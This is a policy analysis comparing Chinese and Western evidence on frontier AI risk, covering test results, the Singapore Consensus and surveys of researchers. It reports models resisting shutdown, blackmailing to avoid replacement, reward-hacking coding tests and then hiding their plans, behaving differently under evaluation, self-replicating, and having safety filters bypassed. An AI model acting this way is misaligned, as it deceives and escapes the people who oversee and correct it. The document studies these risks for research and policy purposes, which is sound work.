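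Many models also answered questions that they should have refused. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than four in five, and 35% refused fewer than one in five. Refusal rates on harmful chemistry questions also varied, and a quarter of models refused fewer than two in five. The models' knowledge of chemistry had grown only slightly over the year, which may be why the chemical index rose least.

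These tests measure knowledge and willingness to answer, not whether a person with the model's help could overcome the practical barriers that Bengio and colleagues describe. Concordia's statement that models have partly surpassed experts is therefore compatible with the Report's caution about real-world risk. Someone who read only the test scores would probably be more worried than someone who read the Report.

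CAICT's November 2025 report does not discuss biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about how important those risks were. The omission does not seem to be a government position, since three days later a white paper on arms control from China's State Council called risks from the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Weapons may have fallen outside CAICT's main concerns because it works on coding models and company products.

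### Manipulation

Chinese tests provide less evidence on manipulation. Concordia AI does not track it, and CAICT's published tests cover coding models, so the evidence comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, the lab put most models in the yellow zone because they could influence people effectively. Bengio and colleagues also concluded that models have this ability, based on a wider range of experiments.

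The laboratory's yellow line is meant to give warning before harm occurs, so a model can cross it into the yellow zone without anyone having misused it. That result sounds more alarming than the Report's statement that manipulation is not yet widespread, but it doesn't contradict it. Bengio and colleagues also had later evidence on real-world use, including cases outside the laboratory.

The February 2026 update covers a newer topic, how well one AI model can persuade another. If companies let agents negotiate or work together, one compromised agent might mislead the rest. The results provide little evidence about whether models can change human minds, so they do not strengthen or weaken the match with the Report.

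### Loss of control

Chinese and Western writers do not always mean the same thing by loss of control. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) describes two senses. In the first, a system stops working according to its rules or human wishes, and in the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An ordinary malfunction could count under the first sense but would not for Bengio and colleagues, so a Chinese document can report a higher likelihood of loss of control without contradicting them.

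Shanghai AI Laboratory avoids much of this problem by testing for specific abilities. In 2025, no model crossed its yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. For deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) were in the yellow. These results are very close to the Report's "early signs" and rest on similar kinds of evidence.

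Concordia AI's figures look more worrying, since its loss-of-control index rose by 50% in a year, the most of the four. Much of the difference comes from what the index measures, as honesty is one of its main indicators. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on an honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or plans. That is reasonable, but a model that lies in a test may be easy to shut down. The rise in the index means that one warning sign has worsened, but not that loss of control has become 50% more likely.

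CAICT accepts that the risk is real but gives it a low place. Its report of November 2025 ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is:

- High priority goes to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems.
- Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are medium priority. The harm is fairly small, but it is likely and the technology is mature.
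- Loss of control and AI self-awareness linked to artificial general intelligence are medium-low. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT thinks it unlikely soon and the technology is immature.
- Low priority covers, for example, uses of AI that are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Multiplying harm by likelihood would not necessarily produce this order. Suppose a chatbot leak does 1 unit of harm and has a 90% chance of happening in a year, while loss of control would do 10,000 units and has a one in 1,000 chance. The expected harm is 0.9 for the leak and 10 for loss of control. With harms of this size, CAICT would put the leak first only if it believed loss of control was far less likely than one in 1,000, or if it gave likelihood and maturity more weight than a simple product would. CAICT does not specify which in its summary.

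Two of CAICT's three criteria, near-term likelihood and technological maturity, describe the present. They suit a regulator with limited staff that must deal with today's products. They work less well for a risk that could develop quickly, because its priority would rise only after the technology had matured. CAICT partly allows for this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

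Bengio and colleagues rank nothing and recommend no policies, so CAICT's list does not contradict any of their findings. They do warn that governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. CAICT has to solve the same problem, and for loss of control it chooses to wait and watch.

It takes this position with knowledge of the Western evidence. In January 2026 CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a separate report on safety governance in industry, described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials even though it had been told to allow shutdown. It also cited an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs when it faced replacement. The report lists "technology getting out of control" among the systemic problems that older security methods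 cannot handle.

Researchers on both sides have seen the same shutdown and blackmail results, but many of the scientists around Bengio regard them as a reason to act now, while CAICT regards them as a reason to prepare. CAICT has not dismissed the evidence, though, and the difference may be shrinking. In September 2026 *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC, which has more power than CAICT, had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

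CAICT also treats AI "self-awareness" as one of the main frontier risks, citing AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence of self-awareness, because agents do not need to be aware of anything to exchange data in a form that people cannot follow. Such exchanges would still make the agents harder to monitor. The Report's definition of loss of control does not require self-awareness.

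### Tests of frontier risk and tests of compliance

The biggest difference is in what the tests are for. CAICT observed in its November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign evaluations use overlapping methods, but that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

The January 2026 report gives the example of an industry alliance that works with CAICT and tests models for content security, data security and ethics. CAICT says this testing helps keep models within compliance limits. The report's foreign example is the evaluation group METR, which sets thresholds for abilities that could cause severe harm and tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI before release. CAICT's own institute found that language models made things up in more than 10% of outputs, and that models that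 also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%.

Compliance tests and tests of dangerous capabilities have different goals. A model could pass a Chinese compliance test by producing no banned political content and leaking no personal data, without anyone having measured how well it helps with an attack. The reverse is also possible. Counting every Chinese test as a safety test would therefore exaggerate how much of China's testing bears on the Report's subjects.

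This contrast is too sharp for China as a whole, because Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and Beijing-AISI all test for frontier risks, and CAICT's coding tests measure malicious use. Compliance testing is more closely tied to companies' legal obligations, while research bodies have done most of the frontier testing in China. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to prepare for compliance tests, whatever their scientists think about the risks.

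CAICT also gives a commercial reason for its emphasis, arguing in the January 2026 report that attention worldwide had moved from broad, large-scale risks to the safety problems that hold back industry's use of AI. Bengio's team moved in nearly the opposite direction that year, narrowing the Report towards risks at the frontier.

### How far the two bodies of evidence are independent

Chinese laboratories and the Report often did not gather separate evidence, so their agreement counts for less. Concordia AI's platform relies heavily on tests from the United States. Its cyberattack scores come partly from benchmarks made at Stanford University and Meta, and its honesty test comes from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and the company Scale AI. If one of those tests makes a danger look greater than it is, Chinese and American researchers who use it will make the same error. PACEbench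 and CAICT's coding tests are better independent checks because Chinese researchers designed them, and their results also showed real but limited danger in 2025.

CAICT's evidence on shutdown and blackmail is second-hand and concerns OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But one of the studies it cites on models that change their behaviour during tests is Chinese. A team at Fudan University reported in May 2025 that some models behave more safely when they recognise an evaluation. CAICT says the effect was clearest in large reasoning models and in agents with memory. Bengio and colleagues raised the same problem about testing before release.

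Chinese test results are much less visible in the Report. Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 edition with seven key developments. For the risks, they cite companies' pre-release tests and security analyses, and they mention no Chinese laboratory's work. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 included Anthropic and OpenAI, so that part of the evidence is American.

Timing explains part of this. CAICT published its results in late November 2025, when the Report was probably close to its final form, and version 1.5 of the Shanghai tests came out the same month as the Report. But Shanghai AI Laboratory's first results had been public since July 2025, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. No Chinese laboratory was among the reviewers, which made such work easier to overlook. Language may also have played a part, since CAICT writes mainly for Chinese companies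 and officials, and most foreign readers rely on newsletters for its findings.

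## What did Chinese and Western researchers agree on in the Singapore Consensus?

Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a list of more than 50 technical problems that deserve research, and that competing companies and countries can work on some of them together. They did not agree on how to rank the problems by importance or on how likely the worst outcomes are. Fifteen of the 113 contributors listed in 2025 worked at institutions in mainland China. That is a much larger share than in the International AI Safety Report, and it grew in the 2026 edition.

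### How the document came about

The meeting of 26 April 2025 was partly a response to the Paris summit two months earlier, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist on the planning committee, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Singapore held the meeting alongside a major machine-learning conference. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta attended, according to Wancore's *Singapore's vision for AI safety bridges the US-China divide*, a repost of a Wired article.

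Most of the content predates the meeting. According to Song, Xue and colleagues in *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an eight-member planning committee prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and 13 other reviews and lists of research problems. The organisations listed as sources are British and American, including Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. At least two of the other sources have authors at Chinese institutions: a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Andrew Yao and others, and a survey of AI alignment by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, led from Peking University. The participants commented on the draft in writing and at the meeting, and the writers revised it several times.

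Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, sat on the planning committee, so they could influence the draft before other participants saw it. None of the five writing coordinators worked at a Chinese institution. Three came from MIT and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and two from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

The document came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. A research paper version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), followed on 24 June. It has 86 authors, 27 fewer than the May list of contributors. The paper leaves out everyone from Anthropic, Meta and Japan's safety institute, but only one of the 15 people at Chinese institutions, Jingren Wang of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The organisers do not seem to have explained the difference. Some employers may have been less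 willing to have staff named on a paper than listed as meeting participants.

### Who took part from China

Tsinghua dominated the Chinese group in 2025. A year later the group was larger and more varied.

| Institution | 2025 contributors | 2026 contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 8, including Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang | 3, including Xue and Zhang |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2 | 5, including its head, Zhou Bowen |
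| Concordia AI | 2 (Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng) | 4, including Tse and Ng |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 (Zeng Yi and Jinyu Fan) | None |
| Beijing Academy of AI | 1 (Juntao Dai) | None |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | None | 1 (Andrew Yao) |
| CAICT | None | 2 |
| Companies | None | 5, from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI |
| Other universities | None | 2, from Fudan and Zhejiang |
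| **Total** | **15 of 113** | **22 of about 120** |

The 2025 count excludes Hongjiang Zhang, whose listed employer, WIZ.AI, is a Singapore company. It lists Zeng Yi under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, following the contributor list, rather than under Beijing-AISI.

Only five of the 15 returned in 2026: Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang, Tse, Ng and Wei Xu of Tsinghua. Zeng, who represents the Chinese government on the International AI Safety Report's panel, is not on the 2026 list. The new company contributors fill a gap, because in 2025 American developers commented on the research agenda and Chinese developers did not. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two of the most important Chinese developers of open-weight models, are absent from both lists.

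Being listed as a contributor commits a person to very little. Song and colleagues describe the contributors as participants in the process who speak "in their individual capacities". They mention no vote or procedure for approving each item, so a contributor could have disliked a passage and still be listed. Co-authorship of the June paper means somewhat more, because co-authors are by convention responsible for a scientific paper's content. Neither kind of listing obliges anyone to do the research or fund it. Xue went further than the list required, calling the document "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" in a statement that Wired quoted.

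### The three research areas

The first area is risk assessment, or measuring how severe and how likely a harm is. One problem is estimating how much a model helps someone who wants to do damage. Researchers can run an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with an AI system to people who attempt it without one. Another problem is giving outside testers access to models that companies guard closely. Song and colleagues propose a system in which the tester could not see or copy the model's parameters, and the developer could not see which tests the tester ran and so could not prepare the model for them.

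This area also includes loss of control. Song and colleagues treat expert disagreement about its likelihood as a reason to study it. They want better measurements of abilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight or acquiring money and computing power, and of how often models use those abilities against their developers' wishes.

The second area is building trustworthy systems. Developers first have to specify what they want, but a system can satisfy the literal instruction while defeating its purpose. In one case, an AI system found flaws in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them.

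Protecting open-weight models is harder still. In 2025, a few dozen training steps on harmful data were often enough to undo the best protections. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that the best methods of removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model withstand up to several hundred steps. They also cite research in which filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's original training data made it more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models protected after training.

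Song and colleagues also suggest research on useful systems that avoid combining high autonomy, broad ability and high intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of these properties can be easy to control. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at one task, predicting the shapes of proteins, and does not act on its own. A robotic lawnmower acts on its own but can do little besides mow.

The third area is control, which covers monitoring and intervention after release. Shutting a system down can be difficult because it may be running on many machines at once, or driving a car, in which case something else has to take over safely. A more capable system might also act to prevent the shutdown. Another problem, called scalable oversight, is how people or weaker AI systems can check the work of stronger ones. One proposal is to have strong systems debate each other so that a weaker judge can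 spot errors. Song and colleagues warn that this might not work for systems far beyond human ability.

They also want research on chips that can report who is running which computing jobs, where and on what scale. In 2025 they added that such chips could block certain jobs. The main text of the 2026 edition instead emphasises reporting and privacy, describing chips that let a company or country prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Both Chinese and American participants probably find this easier to accept than blocking.

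### Items that touch on the rivalry

Two of the research topics bear on disputes between the United States and China. One is distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model. Song and colleagues note, citing DeepSeek, that distillation makes models cheaper to run, but they also want methods to stop people from copying closed models without permission. Such methods would mainly protect American companies, which own most of the leading closed models. The 2026 edition has no passage on preventing distillation in its main text and does not explain the omission.

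The other topic is tracking the distribution of AI chips, "both legal and illegal". American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, so a method that finds smuggled chips would help the United States enforce those controls. Both editions include this topic and list Chinese contributors. The contributors may have accepted it because the same methods could verify a future agreement between the two countries, or they may not have considered themselves responsible for every item. Neither document shows which explanation is correct.

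### What changed in 2026

IMDA updated the document because training methods had improved, AI agents were expected to spread, and misuse through sexual images, scams and cyberattacks was growing, according to its *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. The 2026 edition is therefore closer to current events, with new space for child safety, users' mental health, and AI companies' use of AI to write code and check safety. The 2025 section on controlling artificial general intelligence and superintelligence now has a plainer title, and its passages on containment and corrigibility (how to build systems that let people correct them or switch them off) are gone.

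The warnings are also stronger. Bengio and colleagues write that a major biological attack with help from AI may be possible within months or years. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and state that the open models about to match models with high biological risk lack effective safeguards. The contributors included an employee of Alibaba, a leading developer of open-weight models, and one of CAICT, whose own safety report six months before the meeting had left out biological weapons. Both organisations could say that their staff spoke only for themselves, but it is significant that those staff were willing to be named.

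The Singapore Consensus argues that some models would be dangerous with open weights, but that keeping others closed could hinder science or concentrate power. It does not condemn open release, so it is compatible with the Chinese case for open models and with the practice of American companies that also publish weights.

Chinese research is more visible in the Singapore Consensus than in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments by Pan Xudong and others at Fudan University on whether models can copy themselves, and the Fudan study of models that behave better when they recognise a test. Pan also contributed to the 2026 edition.

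### Why rivals might share safety research

The Singapore Consensus calls some topics "areas of mutual interest", where a developer would gain by sharing its findings even with competitors. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share aviation safety information. The reason it gives is that AI accidents and misuse hurt everyone, including developers and countries that did not cause them.

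Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese company's model has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that would do 100 units of harm to the United States, an expected harm of 2 units a year. If an American laboratory shares a method that halves the chance, the expected harm to the United States falls by 1 unit a year, even though only the Chinese company uses the method. Sharing is worthwhile for the United States if the method gives China less than 1 unit of commercial or military advantage over it. The same calculation applies when a Chinese laboratory shares a method with an American company.

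Most of the topics that Song and colleagues mark as areas of mutual interest fit this condition. They include agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, warnings about newly discovered dangers, and shared records of serious incidents. The 2026 edition adds shared filters that remove material such as weapons instructions from training data. Developers gain little from that material, so they give up little by sharing the filters.

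The argument comes mainly from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), published the same month as the Singapore meeting. None of its 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, and five, including Bengio, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. The Chinese contributors therefore accepted an argument that Western researchers had developed.

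Bucknall and colleagues have better precedents than Boeing and Airbus, which are companies rather than hostile states. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. The two governments later worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect, and most of the objections stem from this.

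### Objections to sharing

**Safety research can make models more capable.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a safety technique that also made models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two dangers: cooperation may speed up AI everywhere, or it may help the weaker rival catch up. Verification methods mostly avoid both dangers, since proving how much computing power a company used does not make its model better. Scalable oversight still carries both. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that it could help developers build systems beyond what humans can reliably monitor, and warned against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net gain in safety.

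**Some safety research depends on secrets.** To judge whether AI could help attack a power grid, researchers may need to know the grid's weak points, which no government would show a rival. Tests of whether AI could help with biological or nuclear weapons raise the same problem. Even an inspector counting chips in a data centre might learn how the building is protected. A dishonest partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

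Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure. In the Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues go further, citing them in support of cooperation on verification, risk-management standards and "risk evaluations". This is not quite a misreading, because Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against joint evaluations, and Song and colleagues wrote only that cooperation could "potentially" benefit both sides. Song and colleagues also noted that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities from a model could be too sensitive to share. The 2026 edition drops the word "potentially", although its summary makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

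**Export controls and sanctions may forbid joint research.** American researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and software and equipment against a list of controlled items. The 2025 Singapore Consensus does not discuss these rules. They matter little for a public research agenda, but they could matter a great deal if a Chinese and an American laboratory wanted to exchange test software or run experiments on the same advanced chips. The agreement is therefore strongest on work that each side can do separately and publish.

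These objections rule out some joint projects but leave a useful set of shared topics. Chinese and American scientists were already working together before the Singapore meeting. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Chinese researchers' agreement to the Singapore agenda does not mean that Chinese laboratories follow it in their own work.

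### Priorities without a ranking

The organisers' web page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives the meeting's goal as "identifying and prioritising" areas of research. The participants identified research topics, but the 2025 text does not rank them or divide money among them. It calls for faster investment without naming an amount and sets no deadlines.

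Song and colleagues do not directly say why there is no ranking, but their method explains much of it. They wanted to include suggestions from universities, companies and civil society, and kept what had broad support. Adding a topic to a list is much easier than persuading the person who proposed it to rank it last. In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement but admit that "not all contributors agree" on how to prioritise the objectives.

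The 2025 Singapore Consensus deliberately leaves out policy and covers only technical research, which it calls necessary but insufficient for safety. That probably made it easier for Chinese and American researchers to appear on the same list, since they did not have to take a position on each other's laws. The 2026 edition goes a little further and asks governments to require more openness and reporting from leading developers, but it does not propose a specific rule.

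It also adds a note for policymakers that groups the research by subject, such as cyberattacks or child safety, and picks out the most urgent work in each. This comes closer to setting priorities, since a funder could use it to choose between two projects on cyberattacks, though not between a project on cyberattacks and one on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also qualify the case for more research, writing that a lack of science may not be the main obstacle to managing the risks. Developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed.

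The list is long and unordered, so "agenda" would be a better word than "priorities", though "priorities" is accurate if it means that these problems deserve more attention than they get. After the 2025 meeting, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub circulated *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, an invitation to a follow-up workshop, in which they asked which of the priorities mattered most and what was missing. The 2026 edition does not record who disagreed about the order or over which problems, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese and Western contributors would rank them differently.

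## Do Chinese and Western scientists also agree outside the joint documents?

Researchers in China and the West publish on many of the same technical problems, and some prominent scientists in both places fear that humans could lose control of AI. It is much less clear whether most of their colleagues share that fear. The main surveys that compare regions date from 2016 and 2023 and sort people by where they studied. A larger survey from 2024 found that few AI researchers put extreme risk first, but about two-thirds of its respondents worked in the United States, Britain or the EU.

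### Surveys of researchers

In a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI researchers estimated how long it would take to reach human-level AI, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 28 years among those with a first degree from a Chinese university and 76 years among those with one from an American university. Many of the Asian respondents were already studying or working outside Asia, so the result is weak evidence about scientists at Chinese institutions.

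The gap has probably shrunk since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) combined the 2023 forecasts of 2,778 researchers from all regions and gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2047. The 2016 forecast from Chinese-educated researchers works out at 2044, so the rest of the field had moved close to it. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the forecast from the same survey in 2022. If opinion can move that far in a year, a 2023 survey is a poor guide to what either group expects in late 2026.

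The 2023 survey also asked about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% for respondents who had graduated in Asia and 5% for those from North America and Europe. Another question asked respondents to divide their expectations among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The Asian and North American groups both gave 5% to the worst outcome, and the Asian group gave more to the best (15% against 10%). The results don't support the idea that researchers from Asia take extreme risk less seriously, but they cannot show what people working in China think, because "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea.

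Some Western researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. An open question produced different results. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 researchers who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

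The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk still gives a small minority, at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. This small share is compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud or propaganda.

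About 8% of the respondents who gave a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China, but O'Donovan and colleagues did not report these respondents' answers separately. They ran the survey only in English and recruited people who had published in English, and only about 5% of those invited completed it. The results are therefore mainly evidence about Western opinion. In the West, the best-known scientists who sign warnings are more worried about extreme risk than most of their colleagues.

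The most detailed numbers for China come from students. Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 for *Survey*. Four in five agreed AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Their greatest concern was surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. About 61% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. These students are not researchers, and the survey is more than two years old, but it suggests that extreme risk was already familiar to elite Chinese students who were optimistic about AI overall.

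None of these surveys measures agreement on research priorities, which the Singapore Consensus left unranked. *Expert Survey* (2025) shows that they can be ranked. It asked researchers from industry, universities and civil society to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research by importance and by how much progress seemed achievable. Nobody appears to have asked comparable groups in China and the West to rate the same list.

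### What Chinese researchers publish

Published papers are a better test of agreement than signatures, because they take researchers time and computing power. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, released on 14 July, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is a rise of nearly 60% in ten months, although the comparison could mislead if either month was unusual. Concordia identified 28 key research groups, 20 at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. The research is therefore spread much more widely than the joint documents' contributor lists.

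Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* picked out 13 papers from June to September 2025, which cover many of the subjects on the Singapore list. The table sorts them by the three research areas of the Singapore Consensus, with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, on its own line because it can serve all three.

| Research area | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | 4 | Whether protein models will produce toxins; whether AI agents copy themselves |
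| Building trustworthy systems | 5 | Resisting harmful retraining; erasing dangerous knowledge |
| Control after release | 1 | Provable safety under extreme threats |
| Interpretability | 3 | What happens inside a model when a user gets around its safeguards |

Concordia calls the selection a subset of the interesting papers from those months, and several papers could fit in more than one row. The table therefore shows the range of subjects, but not what share of the papers each one accounts for.

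One of the papers is about protecting open-weight models, a problem the Singapore Consensus describes as especially hard. Researchers at South China University of Technology trained a model to answer dangerous requests with harmless, irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to build a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model to obey harmful requests, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and becomes less useful to the attacker. Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models, so Chinese researchers have a practical reason to work on this problem regardless of what foreign scientists recommend.

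Another team, from three Chinese universities with Stanford and Princeton, tested AI models that design proteins. They used 429 known toxins and viral proteins and got past the models' safety filters in up to 70% of attempts. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether AI agents would copy themselves in two situations, when demand surged and when the resources they ran on were cut. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency to replicate without control. These scenarios were staged, so the result does not establish that the models could survive outside them.

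Interpretability seems to have been a weak point in Chinese research. An earlier slide report by Concordia AI rated Chinese work on making models robust as strong but found that work on interpreting frontier models was more limited than other directions. By spring 2026, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* listed work on models' internal mechanisms among its main technical subjects, alongside the security of AI agents. The gap may have narrowed, though this impression comes from a newsletter rather than a count of papers.

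Content safety, which in China largely means keeping banned material out of a model's answers, is harder to compare. Concordia collects papers relevant to frontier AI safety, so its total probably leaves out most of this work. The 57 papers show that frontier research is growing, but they don't show its share of all the work that Chinese researchers call safety.

Funding is even harder to trace. Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the student survey, argued in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China had "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. EconoTimes found no figures that could confirm this. Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion of this, but nobody reports how much of the research money went to AI safety. Foreign non-profits have to register an office in China or pass their money through a Chinese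 partner. These rules favour universities and state-backed laboratories and limit how much Western donors can have directly shaped Chinese research.

Chinese companies publish much less about safety than universities do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by the launch date, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The average includes older and less capable models, for which publishing such results mattered less, and companies may have tested models privately. The growth in papers shows what Chinese researchers find worth studying, but it isn't evidence that companies act on that research.

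### Statements and papers written together

Signatories of statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao helps convene, commit themselves to more than signatories of the Singapore Consensus do. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, participants signed the Shanghai Consensus. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that it warned of "increasing evidence" that advanced future systems may deceive people and escape their control. The signatories wanted developers to provide assurances of safety before they proceed, and countries to commit to verifiable limits on AI behaviour. They also asked for investment in systems that are safe by design.

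Earlier statements had mostly placed the dangers in the future. This one said that some existing systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, so signing it meant accepting a claim about the evidence. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, one of the nine AI companies in the SemiAnalysis count. Zhu's signature shows that a founder of one of these companies was willing to support the warning publicly, though not that StepFun had adopted it as policy.

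*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) is a research survey led from Peking University. It covers AI systems that create false beliefs in others for their own benefit, and treats this as a danger that experiments have already demonstrated. The paper is good evidence that Chinese researchers know the international work on deception and find it convincing, but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because any flaws in the existing experiments also affect a review of them.

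### Sceptics and people with other priorities

Many people in China's AI industry put other problems first. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal essay that spread widely online. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates parts of it. Liu feared that a few technology companies would control the best AI while everyone else made do with feeble systems, and expected AI to match Liu's own specialised programming work within a year. This is a serious worry about advanced AI, but its remedy is cheap and open access to the most capable models. A scientist most worried about misuse would be much more cautious about open access.

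*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times, reports that warnings about rogue AI feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China, who expect a strong state to be able to switch off a dangerous system. That expectation is reasonable for a system running in one company's data centre, but less convincing for an open-weight model already copied onto machines in many countries.

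Accounts from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 differ depending on whom the visitors met. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Graylin writes that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo saw a major change in thinking since the previous year. Both accounts can be accurate, because Graylin drew on contacts in companies and close to regulators, while Triolo concentrated on research institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-AISI. Graylin also noticed that the safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control.

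Different expectations about the technology may explain part of the companies' attitude. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". In the blog post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Someone with those beliefs would worry more about jobs and misuse than about AI that nobody can stop. The belief could change quickly, since the same post describes Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself.

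Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, sees the main Chinese debate as one between control and speed. The government wants companies to adopt AI fast without weakening the party's control of information and social order. Lee, who works at an American think tank, finds a smaller community concerned with frontier risk but thinks it has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries. That community's limited authority doesn't show how many scientists privately agree with it.

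Western researchers disagree among themselves at least as openly. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then may have changed some minds. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Familiarity with these ideas may increase concern, but people who are already concerned are also more likely to read about safety, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

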